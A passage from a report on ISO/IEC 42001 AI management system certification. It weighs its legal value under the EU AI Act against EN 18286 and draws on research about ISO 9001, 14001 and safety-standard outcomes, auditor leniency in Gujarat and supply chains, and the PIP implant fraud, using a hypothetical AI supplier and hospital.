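Applying this to AI requires knowing what an AI management system is supposed to achieve. Croft and Hortensius, who were both leaders of the revision of ISO's common text, explain in *A harmonised approach to management system standards* (2021) that each standard must state its intended results in clause 1, and that these are the minimum the system should achieve. The intended results of ISO 14001, for example, include better environmental performance. ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to help an organisation develop, provide or use AI responsibly while it pursues its objectives and meets its obligations.

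A customer who orders 1,000 steel bolts can measure them to find out whether the supplier's quality system worked. No similar test shows whether Tarnbrook acts "responsibly", a term it defines through its own objectives and risk criteria, which the hospital may never see.

The hospital can still use the idea of effectiveness, which ISO's common text defines as how far an organisation carried out its planned activities and achieved its planned results. The hospital could ask Tarnbrook which results it set for the assistant and what it achieved. If one objective is that the assistant asks before deleting a file, Tarnbrook should be able to say how often the assistant did so in the last three months. A certified company that cannot answer has given the hospital little reason to rely on it.

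IAF and ISO also note that accredited certification is only one way to demonstrate conformity with ISO 9001, and that ISO does not promote it over the others. By the same reasoning, a developer without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may manage its AI work well, but it would have to persuade customers by other means, such as letting them send their own auditors.

### What a certificate is worth under the EU AI Act

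The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system that meets Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses. Tarnbrook's assistant might fall under these rules if Tarnbrook sold a version for screening job applicants.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give Tarnbrook a presumption of conformity with Article 17. Under such a presumption, authorities assume that a provider meets a legal requirement because it follows a harmonised standard covering that requirement, though they can still show that it does not.

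A standard gains this effect through a fixed procedure, which the Commission described in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission requests a standard, a European standards organisation writes it, and the Commission reviews the result. If the review is favourable, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not give this presumption. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act. Its adoption in 2026 as EN ISO/IEC 42001 does not change its legal effect, because "EN" shows only that the European standards organisations have adopted a text, while the presumption depends on the standard being cited in the Official Journal.

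*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, attributes the mismatch to the texts' different purposes. International AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. The Joint Research Centre also wanted standards that address the risks of each product and contain requirements precise enough to verify.

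The first criticism is only partly fair to ISO/IEC 42001, because the standard requires an organisation to assess consequences for individuals and societies. The other two criticisms are fairer, since organisations set their own risk limits and auditors do not judge individual products.

Article 17 also contains duties that have no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) gives the example of a strategy for complying with the Act, including its procedures for assessing a system's conformity. Neither ISO 9001 nor ISO/IEC 42001 provides such a strategy.

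### The European standard that does give a presumption

The European standards organisations wrote a separate standard for Article 17, known in draft as prEN 18286. They adopted the final version, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. The Commission announced the publication on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

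Providers have some time to prepare. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July to simplify how it takes effect. CEPA reports that the EU has postponed some of the most demanding duties for high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028.

A provider gains the presumption by following EN 18286, not by holding a certificate. Tarnbrook could reuse much of its ISO/IEC 42001 work, such as its role table and competence records, but would have to add what Article 17 requires for each high-risk system. CEPA expects many companies to adopt both ISO/IEC 42001, because customers around the world recognise it, and EN 18286, for its legal effect. Small suppliers may find it hard to pay for both.

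Even EN 18286 leaves a large gap for frontier developers. It does not cover the AI Act's separate obligations for general-purpose AI models, which the Commission left out of its request for standards. A developer that follows EN 18286 for a hiring tool therefore gains no presumption of conformity for how it trains and tests the model inside that tool.

### Other law and contracts

The United States has no single AI law like the EU's. CEPA describes a mix of existing laws, state rules and voluntary guidance. That guidance includes a risk management framework from NIST, the federal standards agency, but the framework has no official certification comparable to ISO/IEC 42001. Any legal credit for following an international standard would have to come from a particular statute. A supplier that claims its certificate satisfies a state's law should be able to cite the section that says so.

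The certificate is issued under a contract between the certification body and its client. The hospital is not a party to that contract, so it may have no claim under it if the audit was careless. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certification bodies to have insurance or an equivalent for injury, property damage and financial loss, in proportion to their clients' revenue. A note limits this requirement to damage that results from failing to comply with ISO/IEC 42001, and excludes product liability. If the assistant deleted patients' records, the hospital would probably have to claim against Tarnbrook.

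The hospital can protect itself better through its contract with Tarnbrook. It could require Tarnbrook to keep the certificate, to report any suspension or reduction in scope within five working days, and to share the findings of each audit. It could also require the research division's test report for every new model, a report that no auditor working within the present scope would have to review.

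## What certification has achieved in quality, environment and workplace safety

A hospital should know whether certified suppliers do better than others before it makes a certificate a condition of a contract. For more than 20 years, researchers have compared organisations certified to the older standards with uncertified ones on sales, legal compliance, pollution and injuries. Certified organisations do better in most studies. The evidence that certification contributes to the difference is fairly good for injuries, reasonable for legal compliance and mixed for pollution.

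### Selection and effect

A well-run factory can get a certificate cheaply because it has little to change. Certified factories might therefore have fewer accidents even if certification had no effect. Researchers call this selection. To separate it from the effect of certification, they have to estimate how many accidents the same factories would have had without a certificate.

The invented figures below are injuries per 1,000 workers per year. The first group obtained its certificates between the two dates.

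| Group | Before | Three years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories that became certified | 40 | 28 | −12 |
| Uncertified factories of the same size, in the same industries, with the same injury rate at the start | 40 | 35 | −5 |
| All uncertified factories | 60 | 51 | −9 |

The later figures, 28 for certified factories and 51 for the rest, overstate the effect of certification, because the certified factories already had a third fewer injuries before they applied. Comparing the certified factories with their own past is better than taking the 45% gap between the groups. Their injuries fell by 30%, but some of that fall would have happened anyway, since injuries also fell at the matched factories, perhaps because everyone was buying safer machines.

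Injuries at the matched factories fell by 5 per 1,000 workers, which is the best estimate of what would have happened at the certified factories without certification. Injuries at the certified factories fell by 12, so the effect of certification is the difference, 7. This method is called difference-in-differences. The certified factories had 28 injuries per 1,000 workers, 20% fewer than the 35 expected without certification.

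Ontario's workplace insurance board launched a voluntary safety management programme shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, so a before-and-after study without a comparison group would have mixed the programme's effects with the pandemic's. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) describes a study that matched participating firms with others and examined injury rates both with and without COVID-19 cases.

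Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can observe. Suppose a factory appoints a new director who cares about safety, applies for a certificate and replaces the dangerous machines, while the matched factory has no such director. The study would credit certification with an improvement that the director might have made without it. This is a particular problem for research on leadership, because managers' commitment can easily cause both the certificate and the better results.

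How much selection matters depends on how the certificate is used. A hospital choosing between two suppliers can benefit from selection, since the certificate may point to the better-run company whether or not certification improved it. A government considering compulsory certification needs to know whether certification itself improves companies, because a certificate that every company must hold no longer distinguishes the good ones from the bad.

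### Sales, jobs and survival

In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies to compare those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality standard, with similar companies that did not. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the companies that survived, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment, payroll and average earnings. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

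If anything, comparing only the survivors understates the adopters' advantage, because more of the weaker non-adopters had already closed. But the standard may not have caused the adopters' growth. A company about to win a large customer may need a certificate to get the order, in which case the order would have caused both the adoption and the growth.

*The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* (Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch, 2005) followed a different group of companies, all certified manufacturers on the US stock market from 1987 to 1997, and compared each with uncertified companies. (ISO 9000 is the series that includes ISO 9001.) Financial performance improved after certification, but the size and timing of the gain depended on how the comparison group was chosen, so the direction of the result is more reliable than any single figure. The sample excludes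 private companies, which are often smaller and may find certification harder to afford.

Neither study measured whether customers received fewer faulty products. Sales can rise because a company's work has improved, or because buyers trust the certificate while the work stays the same. Corbett and colleagues mention the view that the standard is too generic to improve performance but can still signal good management. Higher sales benefit the company's owners in either case, but a hospital that wants an AI assistant to stop deleting files would be helped only if the work had improved.

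### Compliance with the law

The most informative study of legal compliance is Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005). They examined 3,709 US industrial facilities subject to air pollution law, of which 151 were certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, by December 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as out of compliance. This is a good measure because regulators decide it rather than the facility's own managers.

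Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and uncertified facilities 12.5%, a gap of about four days a year. Potoski and Prakash estimated a reduction of 7.7 percentage points in time out of compliance, which they put at about 25 days a year, after adjusting for each facility's record in 1995 and 1996, its size, industry, inspections and state policies, and its decision to seek a certificate.

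The adjusted gap is larger because selection seems to have worked in the opposite direction from the invented table. Facilities that always complied and facilities that never did were both unlikely to seek a certificate. Those in between, which had a problem and some prospect of solving it, were the most likely to apply. According to the model, the certified facilities would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time without their certificates. Comparing them with the average uncertified facility therefore hides most of the improvement.

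That 19% is an estimate of something nobody observed, and there are several reasons to be careful with it:

- With only 151 certified facilities, the margin of error is wide. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 14 percentage points, or from 4 to 52 days a year.
- The main model assumes that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more likely to seek a certificate. Potoski and Prakash argue that the law mostly governs equipment and procedures instead of amounts emitted, and they got similar results with other methods.
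- The raw averages do not quite fit together. The paper also gives 11.4% as the average for all 3,709 facilities, which is impossible if the uncertified 96% averaged 12.5%.
- Some facilities may have joined other voluntary programmes that deserve part of the credit.

The finding still matters for ISO/IEC 42001. ISO 14001 required a commitment to comply and a management system to support it, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does, but it did not require facilities to show that their compliance had improved. If the estimate is roughly right, a standard that sets no performance levels can change what an organisation does.

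Potoski and Prakash suggest two explanations but tested neither. Some facilities break the law because they do not know what it requires, and a management system makes someone responsible for finding out. This explanation could apply to an AI company where teams release updates because nobody told them that a test was unfinished. Other facilities break the law on purpose, and regular outside audits make this harder to conceal. This second explanation depends on a rule that the company is not free to rewrite.

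Air pollution law was such a rule, and inspectors enforced it. Potoski and Prakash explicitly do not claim that ISO 14001 would have worked under weaker regulation. Their study therefore supports using certification alongside regulation, but not as a substitute for it.

### Pollution

A company can comply with the law and still pollute heavily, so researchers have also looked at emissions. In a second paper, *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash analysed over 3,000 US facilities and found that the certified ones reduced their pollution more than the others. The "weak sword" is the standard's limited power to monitor members and punish those that break their promises.

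Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019) found more limited benefits in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, their study of toxic releases by American makers of transport equipment. They concluded that encouraging certification might be an effective way to reduce on-site pollution at large firms, but that other economic incentives or regulation might be necessary for small firms and for off-site pollution.

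*Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001*, by Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues (2017), is the widest survey of this research. They found 2,796 candidate studies published between 1996 and 2015 and kept the 94 that met their standards for relevance and method. The table gives some of their counts.

| Outcome | Studies that examined it | Studies that found an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance | 14 | 14 |
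| Company image and relations with outsiders | 22 | 20 |
| Energy and resource use | 13 | 12 |
| Waste | 19 | 16 |
| Environmental performance in general | 14 | 9 |
| Air pollution | 16 | 10 |
| Control of documents | 5 | 2 |
| Water contamination | 6 | 2 |

Boiral and colleagues count *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions* (King, Lenox and Terlaak, 2005) among the five studies that found no significant improvement in general environmental performance. One study of energy use found that uncertified firms did better.

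The pattern is plausible. Saving energy and reducing waste also save money, so a company has its own reasons to do both once a management system has drawn attention to them. A better image also benefits the company directly. Cleaner air and water mostly benefit other people, and the results for these are less consistent. The AI harms that most worry outsiders are like air and water pollution in this respect, since the developer may suffer little from them.

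Counting studies in this way gives a questionnaire completed by 50 managers the same weight as an analysis of thousands of inspection records, and it does not show how large each improvement was. In 81% of the papers, the researchers measured environmental impact by asking people for their opinion. Only 14% used databases such as official records of toxic releases. Of the papers that specified who answered, about three-quarters had asked environmental managers, who often run the system. Only 17% of all the papers dealt with the possibility that respondents wanted to look good.

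Journals may also be more likely to publish positive results. In *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?*, Liston-Heyes and Heyes found substantial publication bias in research on whether exporting makes companies more likely to seek a certificate. That research covers why companies adopt the standard and not what it achieves, but many of the same journals publish both kinds. Boiral and colleagues describe the results in their field as predictable and optimistic.

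The burdens of certification are easier to establish than its benefits. In 18 of the 94 studies, researchers reported problems with cost or a lack of resources, and in 12 they reported bureaucracy and excessive documents. Potoski and Prakash cite an initial cost of between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility, and all three plant managers they interviewed about certification considered the paperwork substantial. These findings do not contradict the benefits, since a company can keep better records and still complain about them. But the only change an outsider can safely assume is that the company has more documents.

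### Injuries

The best evidence that certification reduces harm comes from workplace safety. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, studied OHSAS 18001, the basis for ISO 45001. They linked records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies to US Bureau of Labor Statistics injury data for individual workplaces.

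Viswanathan and colleagues found that workplaces that sought a certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. After matching them with similar workplaces and comparing the changes over time, they estimated that certification reduced the total number of injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases serious enough to require a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

This design is stronger than most in the environmental review because the researchers counted cases instead of asking managers for their impressions. It still relies on employers to record injuries accurately, and certification could distort the count in either direction. A workplace with a new reporting procedure may record small injuries it used to miss, which would make the true reduction larger than 20%. If managers pressure staff to keep the numbers low, the true reduction would be smaller.

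Matching on past injuries also cannot rule out that a committed director brought about both the certification and the fewer injuries, so certification may not account for all of the 20%. The figure is also an average. It gives a buyer a reason to prefer certified suppliers as a group, but a particular certified factory may still be more dangerous than an uncertified one.

Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, reached a similar conclusion with a different sample, 211 certified manufacturers listed on the US stock market. Safety, sales growth, labour productivity and profitability all improved more than expected. The gains were larger at companies with complex and tightly coupled operations, where many parts interact and a fault in one quickly affects the next.

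This may be encouraging for AI, since a single faulty model can affect every product built on it within hours. But the companies in the study were manufacturers whose managers could see where a process had broken down and the consequences. An AI developer has the same tight coupling, but the harm often occurs at a customer's premises, where the developer's staff do not see it.

This reduction is larger than the slight fall in injuries that Levine and Toffel found under ISO 9001. Both standards cover management responsibility and training, but ISO 9001 is not specifically about safety. The samples and methods differ, so the comparison is only a hint that general requirements for good management do not automatically reduce a particular kind of harm, and that much depends on what the standard directs people to look for. Unlike ISO 45001, ISO/IEC 42001 does not require all staff to be aware of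 hazards and past incidents.

ISO 45001 also goes further than the standard these researchers studied. The certification body Bureau Veritas describes workers' role in identifying hazards as a significant new concept in ISO 45001, and says the standard extends to burnout, harassment and stress. If involving workers makes a difference, the older results may understate what ISO 45001 can do. They would then be a less suitable guide to ISO/IEC 42001, which has no comparable requirement.

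The age of the data also limits the whole comparison. Corbett and colleagues' data end in 1997, and Potoski and Prakash's end in 2001. ISO introduced its common text for management system standards in the 2010s, so these companies were working to earlier editions. Those editions already required management to set a policy and train staff, but they did not set out the eight duties of top management in the form that clause 5.1 does now. No study described here isolates the effect of that clause.

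### Commitment, training and involvement

Clauses 5.1, 7.2 and 7.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 are based on the idea that a management system works when executives support it and staff have the skill and knowledge to apply it, and the environmental research supports this idea. Boiral and colleagues reviewed 94 studies. Researchers emphasised managers' support and commitment as a condition for success in 17 of them, the involvement, training and empowerment of employees in 12, and the integration of the standard with existing practices in 11. This integration resembles another duty in clause 5.1.

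Managers' commitment matters because they decide whether a system gets money and staff, and they can overcome resistance from people who regard it as extra work. Without their support, an organisation is more likely to adopt the standard symbolically, gaining a certificate while daily work stays much the same.

Some researchers asked whether certification itself improves these things.

| Change after certification | Studies that examined it | Studies that found an improvement |
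|---|---|---|
| Managers' involvement | 5 | 4 |
| Employees' training and knowledge | 6 | 5 |
| Employees' involvement | 13 | 9 |

These numbers are small, and the measurements are weak. Boiral and colleagues note that researchers usually judged employees' commitment by asking managers. Only 12% of the 94 papers include employees' own opinions. A manager who has just spent a year and $100,000 on a certificate is not the best judge of whether it made staff care more about the environment, and is an even worse judge of managers' own commitment.

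The training result is probably the most believable of the three, because certification requires organisations to address gaps in competence, and an auditor can check whether they did. But trained people may still not report a problem, as with Tarnbrook's support staff.

The findings on commitment also make it harder to use a certificate as evidence of leadership. If certification works mainly where managers are committed, readers need to know whether managers are committed before relying on the certificate, but that is what they hoped to learn from it. A certificate can be evidence of commitment only if auditors can tell committed managers from uncommitted ones and refuse certification where managers are uncommitted. None of the outcome studies tested whether auditors can do this.

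Audits can be tested by comparing their results with firms' later performance. In Alberta, firms in a safety certification programme receive an audit score. *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program* describes an evaluation of whether certified firms had lower injury rates, and whether a firm's audit score was related to its injury rate. The second question is more useful to a customer comparing two certified suppliers. It is also a fairer test of the auditors, because it depends on whether they can tell a good system from a mediocre one.

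Most studies that looked at certificate age found that the standard worked better in companies that had been certified for longer. This may be because new habits take years to form, or because companies that gained nothing had already let their certificates lapse. Larger companies, which had more resources, also tended to do better. Companies that sought a certificate for internal reasons, such as reducing waste, seem to have had better results than those responding to outside pressure, although the findings on outside pressure conflict.

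Researchers also disagree about early adopters. Four studies found that companies that certified early to ISO 14001 took the standard more seriously than later adopters. Three others found that early adopters showed no better environmental performance or commitment. Every company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate today is an early adopter, so this disagreement applies to them. Their certificates are also recent, so even a well-designed study might find little improvement yet.

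### What nobody can yet measure for AI

All the stronger studies used outcomes recorded in the same way at certified and uncertified organisations, before and after certification. For AI, most such records do not exist.

| Outcome | What researchers used in the older fields | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and survival | Company accounts and business records | The same records, which do not measure harm |
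| Legal compliance | Regulators' month-by-month lists of facilities out of compliance | No comparable history, because most AI laws are new |
| Pollution | Yearly reports of toxic releases from each facility | No common unit of harm that all developers report |
| Injuries | Injury and illness cases at each workplace | Scattered reports from users, who may not know that AI was involved |
| Quality of the management system | Audit scores, in Alberta | Confidential lists of nonconformities |

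Sales are therefore likely to be the first outcome that anyone can study. A company might well find that its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate helps it win contracts, as certificates for earlier standards seem to have done. That finding would help other companies decide whether to pay for an audit, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether the certified company's AI had become less harmful.

Model evaluation scores are difficult to use as a substitute for injury rates. A factory's injury rate before certification is a reasonable guide to what it would have been three years later without certification. An AI developer may replace its model several times in those three years, each time with a more capable one. If a certified developer's newest model scores higher on a test of dangerous capabilities, this could just mean that the model is better at everything. A researcher would need similar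 uncertified developers for comparison, and very few companies train the most capable models.

The worst harms present a different problem because they are rare. Suppose certification reduced some type of serious accident by 20%, as Viswanathan and colleagues estimated for injuries. A study of two equal groups would have about an even chance of detecting this if there were about 200 accidents in the uncertified group and 160 in the certified one. If there were only 20 and 16, the difference could easily be due to chance. Minor workplace injuries are common enough for such a study, but waiting for 200 disasters involving frontier AI models would be unacceptable.

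The 20% reduction shows that management systems can reduce harms that happen often enough for people to notice, count and learn from them. It does not show whether they also prevent rare, severe ones. A procedure that reduces everyday injuries, such as wearing gloves, may do nothing to prevent an explosion. Similarly, an AI developer could respond to its certification by dealing with wrongly deleted files more quickly, without changing its decisions about releasing dangerous models.

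There appears to be no published study comparing outcomes at organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001 with those at matched uncertified ones. Such a study would be surprising this early, because even a company certified in January 2025, as Anthropic was, is still in its first three-year certification cycle. Potoski and Prakash measured compliance in the fourth and fifth years after ISO 14001 was published. The equivalent years for ISO/IEC 42001 would be 2027 and 2028.

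Researchers could begin collecting the baseline now, because they cannot go back and measure how staff behaved before a company was certified. They could survey employees as well as managers, both at companies that plan to seek a certificate and at similar companies that do not, and ask whether they would report an alarming test result and what happened the last time somebody did.

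## How certification goes wrong, and what has corrected it

The 20% average fall in injuries after certification may include workplaces where certification changed nothing. Some companies run a management system mainly for the auditors, and auditors who depend on those companies for income have a reason to accept it. In the worst cases, companies have hidden evidence or bought ready-made evidence.

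### Certificates without changed work

A company can profit from adopting a standard symbolically, without changing daily work, because customers see the certificate but rarely see the work. If a certificate alone wins Tarnbrook a hospital contract, changing how its engineers release updates raises costs without increasing sales.

For a 2007 article, Olivier Boiral interviewed staff at nine Canadian organisations certified to ISO 14001. He described much of what they did for the standard as ceremonial. People hurried to update documents before an audit, and many employees had little to do with the environmental management system between audits.

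Companies can also choose how far to comply. ISO-certified firms in China have varied their compliance depending on their customers' preferences, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties the firms expected from them. The environmental performance of facilities certified to ISO 14001 has depended on how well each facility implemented the standard. Two suppliers with identical certificates may therefore differ a great deal.

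An auditor can often detect symbolic adoption by comparing document dates with release dates. Suppose Tarnbrook's product group released 24 updates in 2026 and can produce a risk assessment for each. If the document histories show that staff created 19 of the 24 in January 2027, a month before the stage 2 audit, those 19 cannot have influenced the releases. An auditor who checked only that each assessment existed would miss this.

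The Chinese evidence suggests that attentive customers reduce the problem. A hospital could ask Tarnbrook for the assessment of a particular update and the date the assessment was created, and make late assessments a breach of contract. This works less well for harms to people other than the customer, because the hospital has little reason to check for them.

### Auditors whom the client chooses and pays

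ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certification bodies, acknowledges that income from clients can threaten impartiality. A certification body that refuses a certificate may lose the client's fees for the next three years, and other companies may hear that it is strict.

Practitioners tend to believe that auditors are independent. In Canada, auditors, accreditation inspectors and corporate environmental managers have maintained this belief partly through stereotypes, stories and reference to procedures, so their confidence is weak evidence that the audits are independent.

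Better evidence comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the factory and the regulator.

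The system already had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Audit firms could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Doing one properly at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. At the price factories paid, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

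The experiment covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were eligible for these audits. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
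- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some factories still under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let them compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

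| Result | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| How far auditors overstated the share of readings within the legal limit | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |
| Readings for airborne particles that auditors placed just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Readings in the same narrow range when engineers back-checked them | 19% | 14% |

In the old system, auditors reported 7% of airborne particle readings as above the limit, while the back-checks found 59%. In the reformed system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

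In the second year, fifteen audit firms worked in both systems, and they reported more pollution at factories in the reformed one. Their honesty therefore depended partly on who was paying them and who might check their work, and the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

About six months after the last audit, factories in the reformed group also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the other group increased the estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the highest readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were real.

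The dirtiest factories accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties explain this well. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate audits changed factories' behavior where the regulator was likely to act on the results.

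The researchers introduced the reforms together, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers also argue that the reforms depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher pay and continue as before. If back-checks were the only reform, auditors would still seek a reputation for leniency so that factories would hire them again.

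The reforms cost about $1,300 per factory and had estimated benefits of $7,300, though the researchers call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effects could weaken over a longer period, for example if auditors and back-checkers began to collude.

### Which auditors find more

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), a much larger study without random assignment, suggests the same conclusion. It analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. One large auditing firm carried out all the audits, and its auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

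| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the supplier before | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained team member had taken one more course in auditing skills | 0.14 more |
| The team included men and women, instead of only men | Nearly 0.5 more |
| The visit was unannounced | 0.2 more, possibly due to chance |

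Short and colleagues compared audits of the same supplier at different times, which controls for fixed differences between suppliers, such as their industry. They also accounted for the number of earlier audits, since suppliers tend to correct faults after each one. More experienced auditors also found more violations, though each further year of experience added less. Auditors with graduate degrees did not find significantly more violations than those without.

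The first result probably reflects leniency, because it is hard to see why a factory would have fewer real faults whenever it pays for its own audit. Still, more reported violations do not always mean a more accurate audit, since a strict auditor may record trivial faults.

The effect of payment looks small compared with the Gujarat result. The two studies measured different things, and the Gujarat reforms changed much more than who paid. A large international firm may also have more to lose from a scandal than a small local one, which would limit how lenient it is.

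*Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) uses these findings to argue that audited organisations should not pay their auditors, and that auditors should be rotated and trained in audit skills. Training is the easiest of these for a certification body to adopt, because it doesn't require changing how the market works. Rotation is worth having but is clearly not enough. Gujarat already limited audit firms to three consecutive years at a factory, but the next firm had the same reason to please its client.

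Managers at several auditing firms told Short and colleagues that they assigned auditors mostly by language and availability. Few worried about sending the same person back, and some pointed out that a returning auditor works faster. A customer with enough influence could ask for a new lead auditor at each recertification and for evidence of recent training.

### From pollution readings to leadership

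A back-check works in Gujarat because a second person can measure the same chimney with the same equipment. If two readings taken within two weeks of each other differ by a factor of three, one is probably wrong. But two competent auditors could interview Tarnbrook's head of product on the same day and disagree in good faith about whether the answers show commitment.

Honest disagreement between auditors would make a lenient one harder to detect. Suppose that honest auditors reach a different conclusion from the back-checker in 20% of leadership audits, and a lenient one does so in 30%. An accreditation body would need roughly 110 back-checks to have an 80% chance of identifying the lenient auditor, while wrongly accusing an honest one only 5% of the time. For an auditor who did 30 certification audits a year, that would take nearly four years, even if every audit were back-checked.

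Accuracy pay could also narrow what auditors record. If they earned more by agreeing with the back-checker, they would have a reason to concentrate on facts nobody could dispute, such as whether the minutes list the required topics. They might stop recording uncomfortable impressions that another auditor may not share.

Some of the facts behind a judgement about leadership are easier to check. A second auditor could confirm that the management review took place, that the head of product moved two engineers to testing in March, and that the first auditor interviewed the people named in the report. The second auditor could call five of the 20 interviewees and repeat two questions in an afternoon. These checks would catch an auditor who had invented evidence, but not one who had interpreted genuine evidence too generously.

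Random assignment and central payment would carry over more easily than back-checks because they do not require leadership to be measurable. They would stop Tarnbrook from shopping for a lenient certification body. But the experiment does not show that they work without back-checks, and Duflo and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they would. Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors. If only one certification body on the list knew how to assess tests for dangerous capabilities, random assignment would usually give Tarnbrook a less competent one.

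The effect on behaviour is the least certain to carry over to frontier AI developers. Gujarat's dirtiest factories faced closure if an auditor told the truth. A frontier developer whose auditor honestly reported weak leadership might lose its certificate and some customers, but it could keep training models.

### Evidence hidden before the auditor arrives

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone in its approved design. European law required an independent body to approve and monitor PIP's quality system, and the company had chosen the German certification body TÜV Rheinland.

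TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. They assessed the quality system and the implants' design documents, but never inspected PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. PIP's founder later told police that staff had hidden evidence of the unapproved silicone before the visits. The French regulator found the silicone when it inspected the factory in March 2010. By then, around 300,000 women had received PIP's implants. In 2013, a French court sentenced the founder to four years in prison for fraud.

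Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not buying enough approved silicone. TÜV Rheinland said that it had done what the law required and that PIP had deceived it too.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the bodies that certify medical devices had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all necessary steps to fulfil their obligations. The court also held that their role was to protect patients, but left the conditions for their liability to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim.

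A court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, but France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

Regulation (EU) 2017/745 changed the EU's rules for medical devices. The bodies that assess many manufacturers' quality systems must now visit without notice at least once every five years and test samples of the devices. This addresses both of PIP's advantages, which were knowing when the auditors would come and knowing that they would not test an implant.

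ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent rule. Tarnbrook's auditors give notice and do not test the model. They could still borrow Schmitt's idea of comparing a company's claims with records it keeps for other reasons. If a test report describes 40 hours of testing on a new model, the bill for computing time should show it. An auditor could also ask a customer which version of the assistant it is using, and check whether Tarnbrook has a test report for that version.

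How much surprise visits help depends on what a company has to hide. Barrels of silicone take time to move, so an inspector who arrives unexpectedly may see them. If a manager habitually mocks anyone who suggests a delay, there is nothing physical to hide, and staff may be as afraid to describe the habit during a surprise visit as during a scheduled one. At Tarnbrook, a surprise visit would be most useful for reaching the weekend support team before anyone could rehearse with them.

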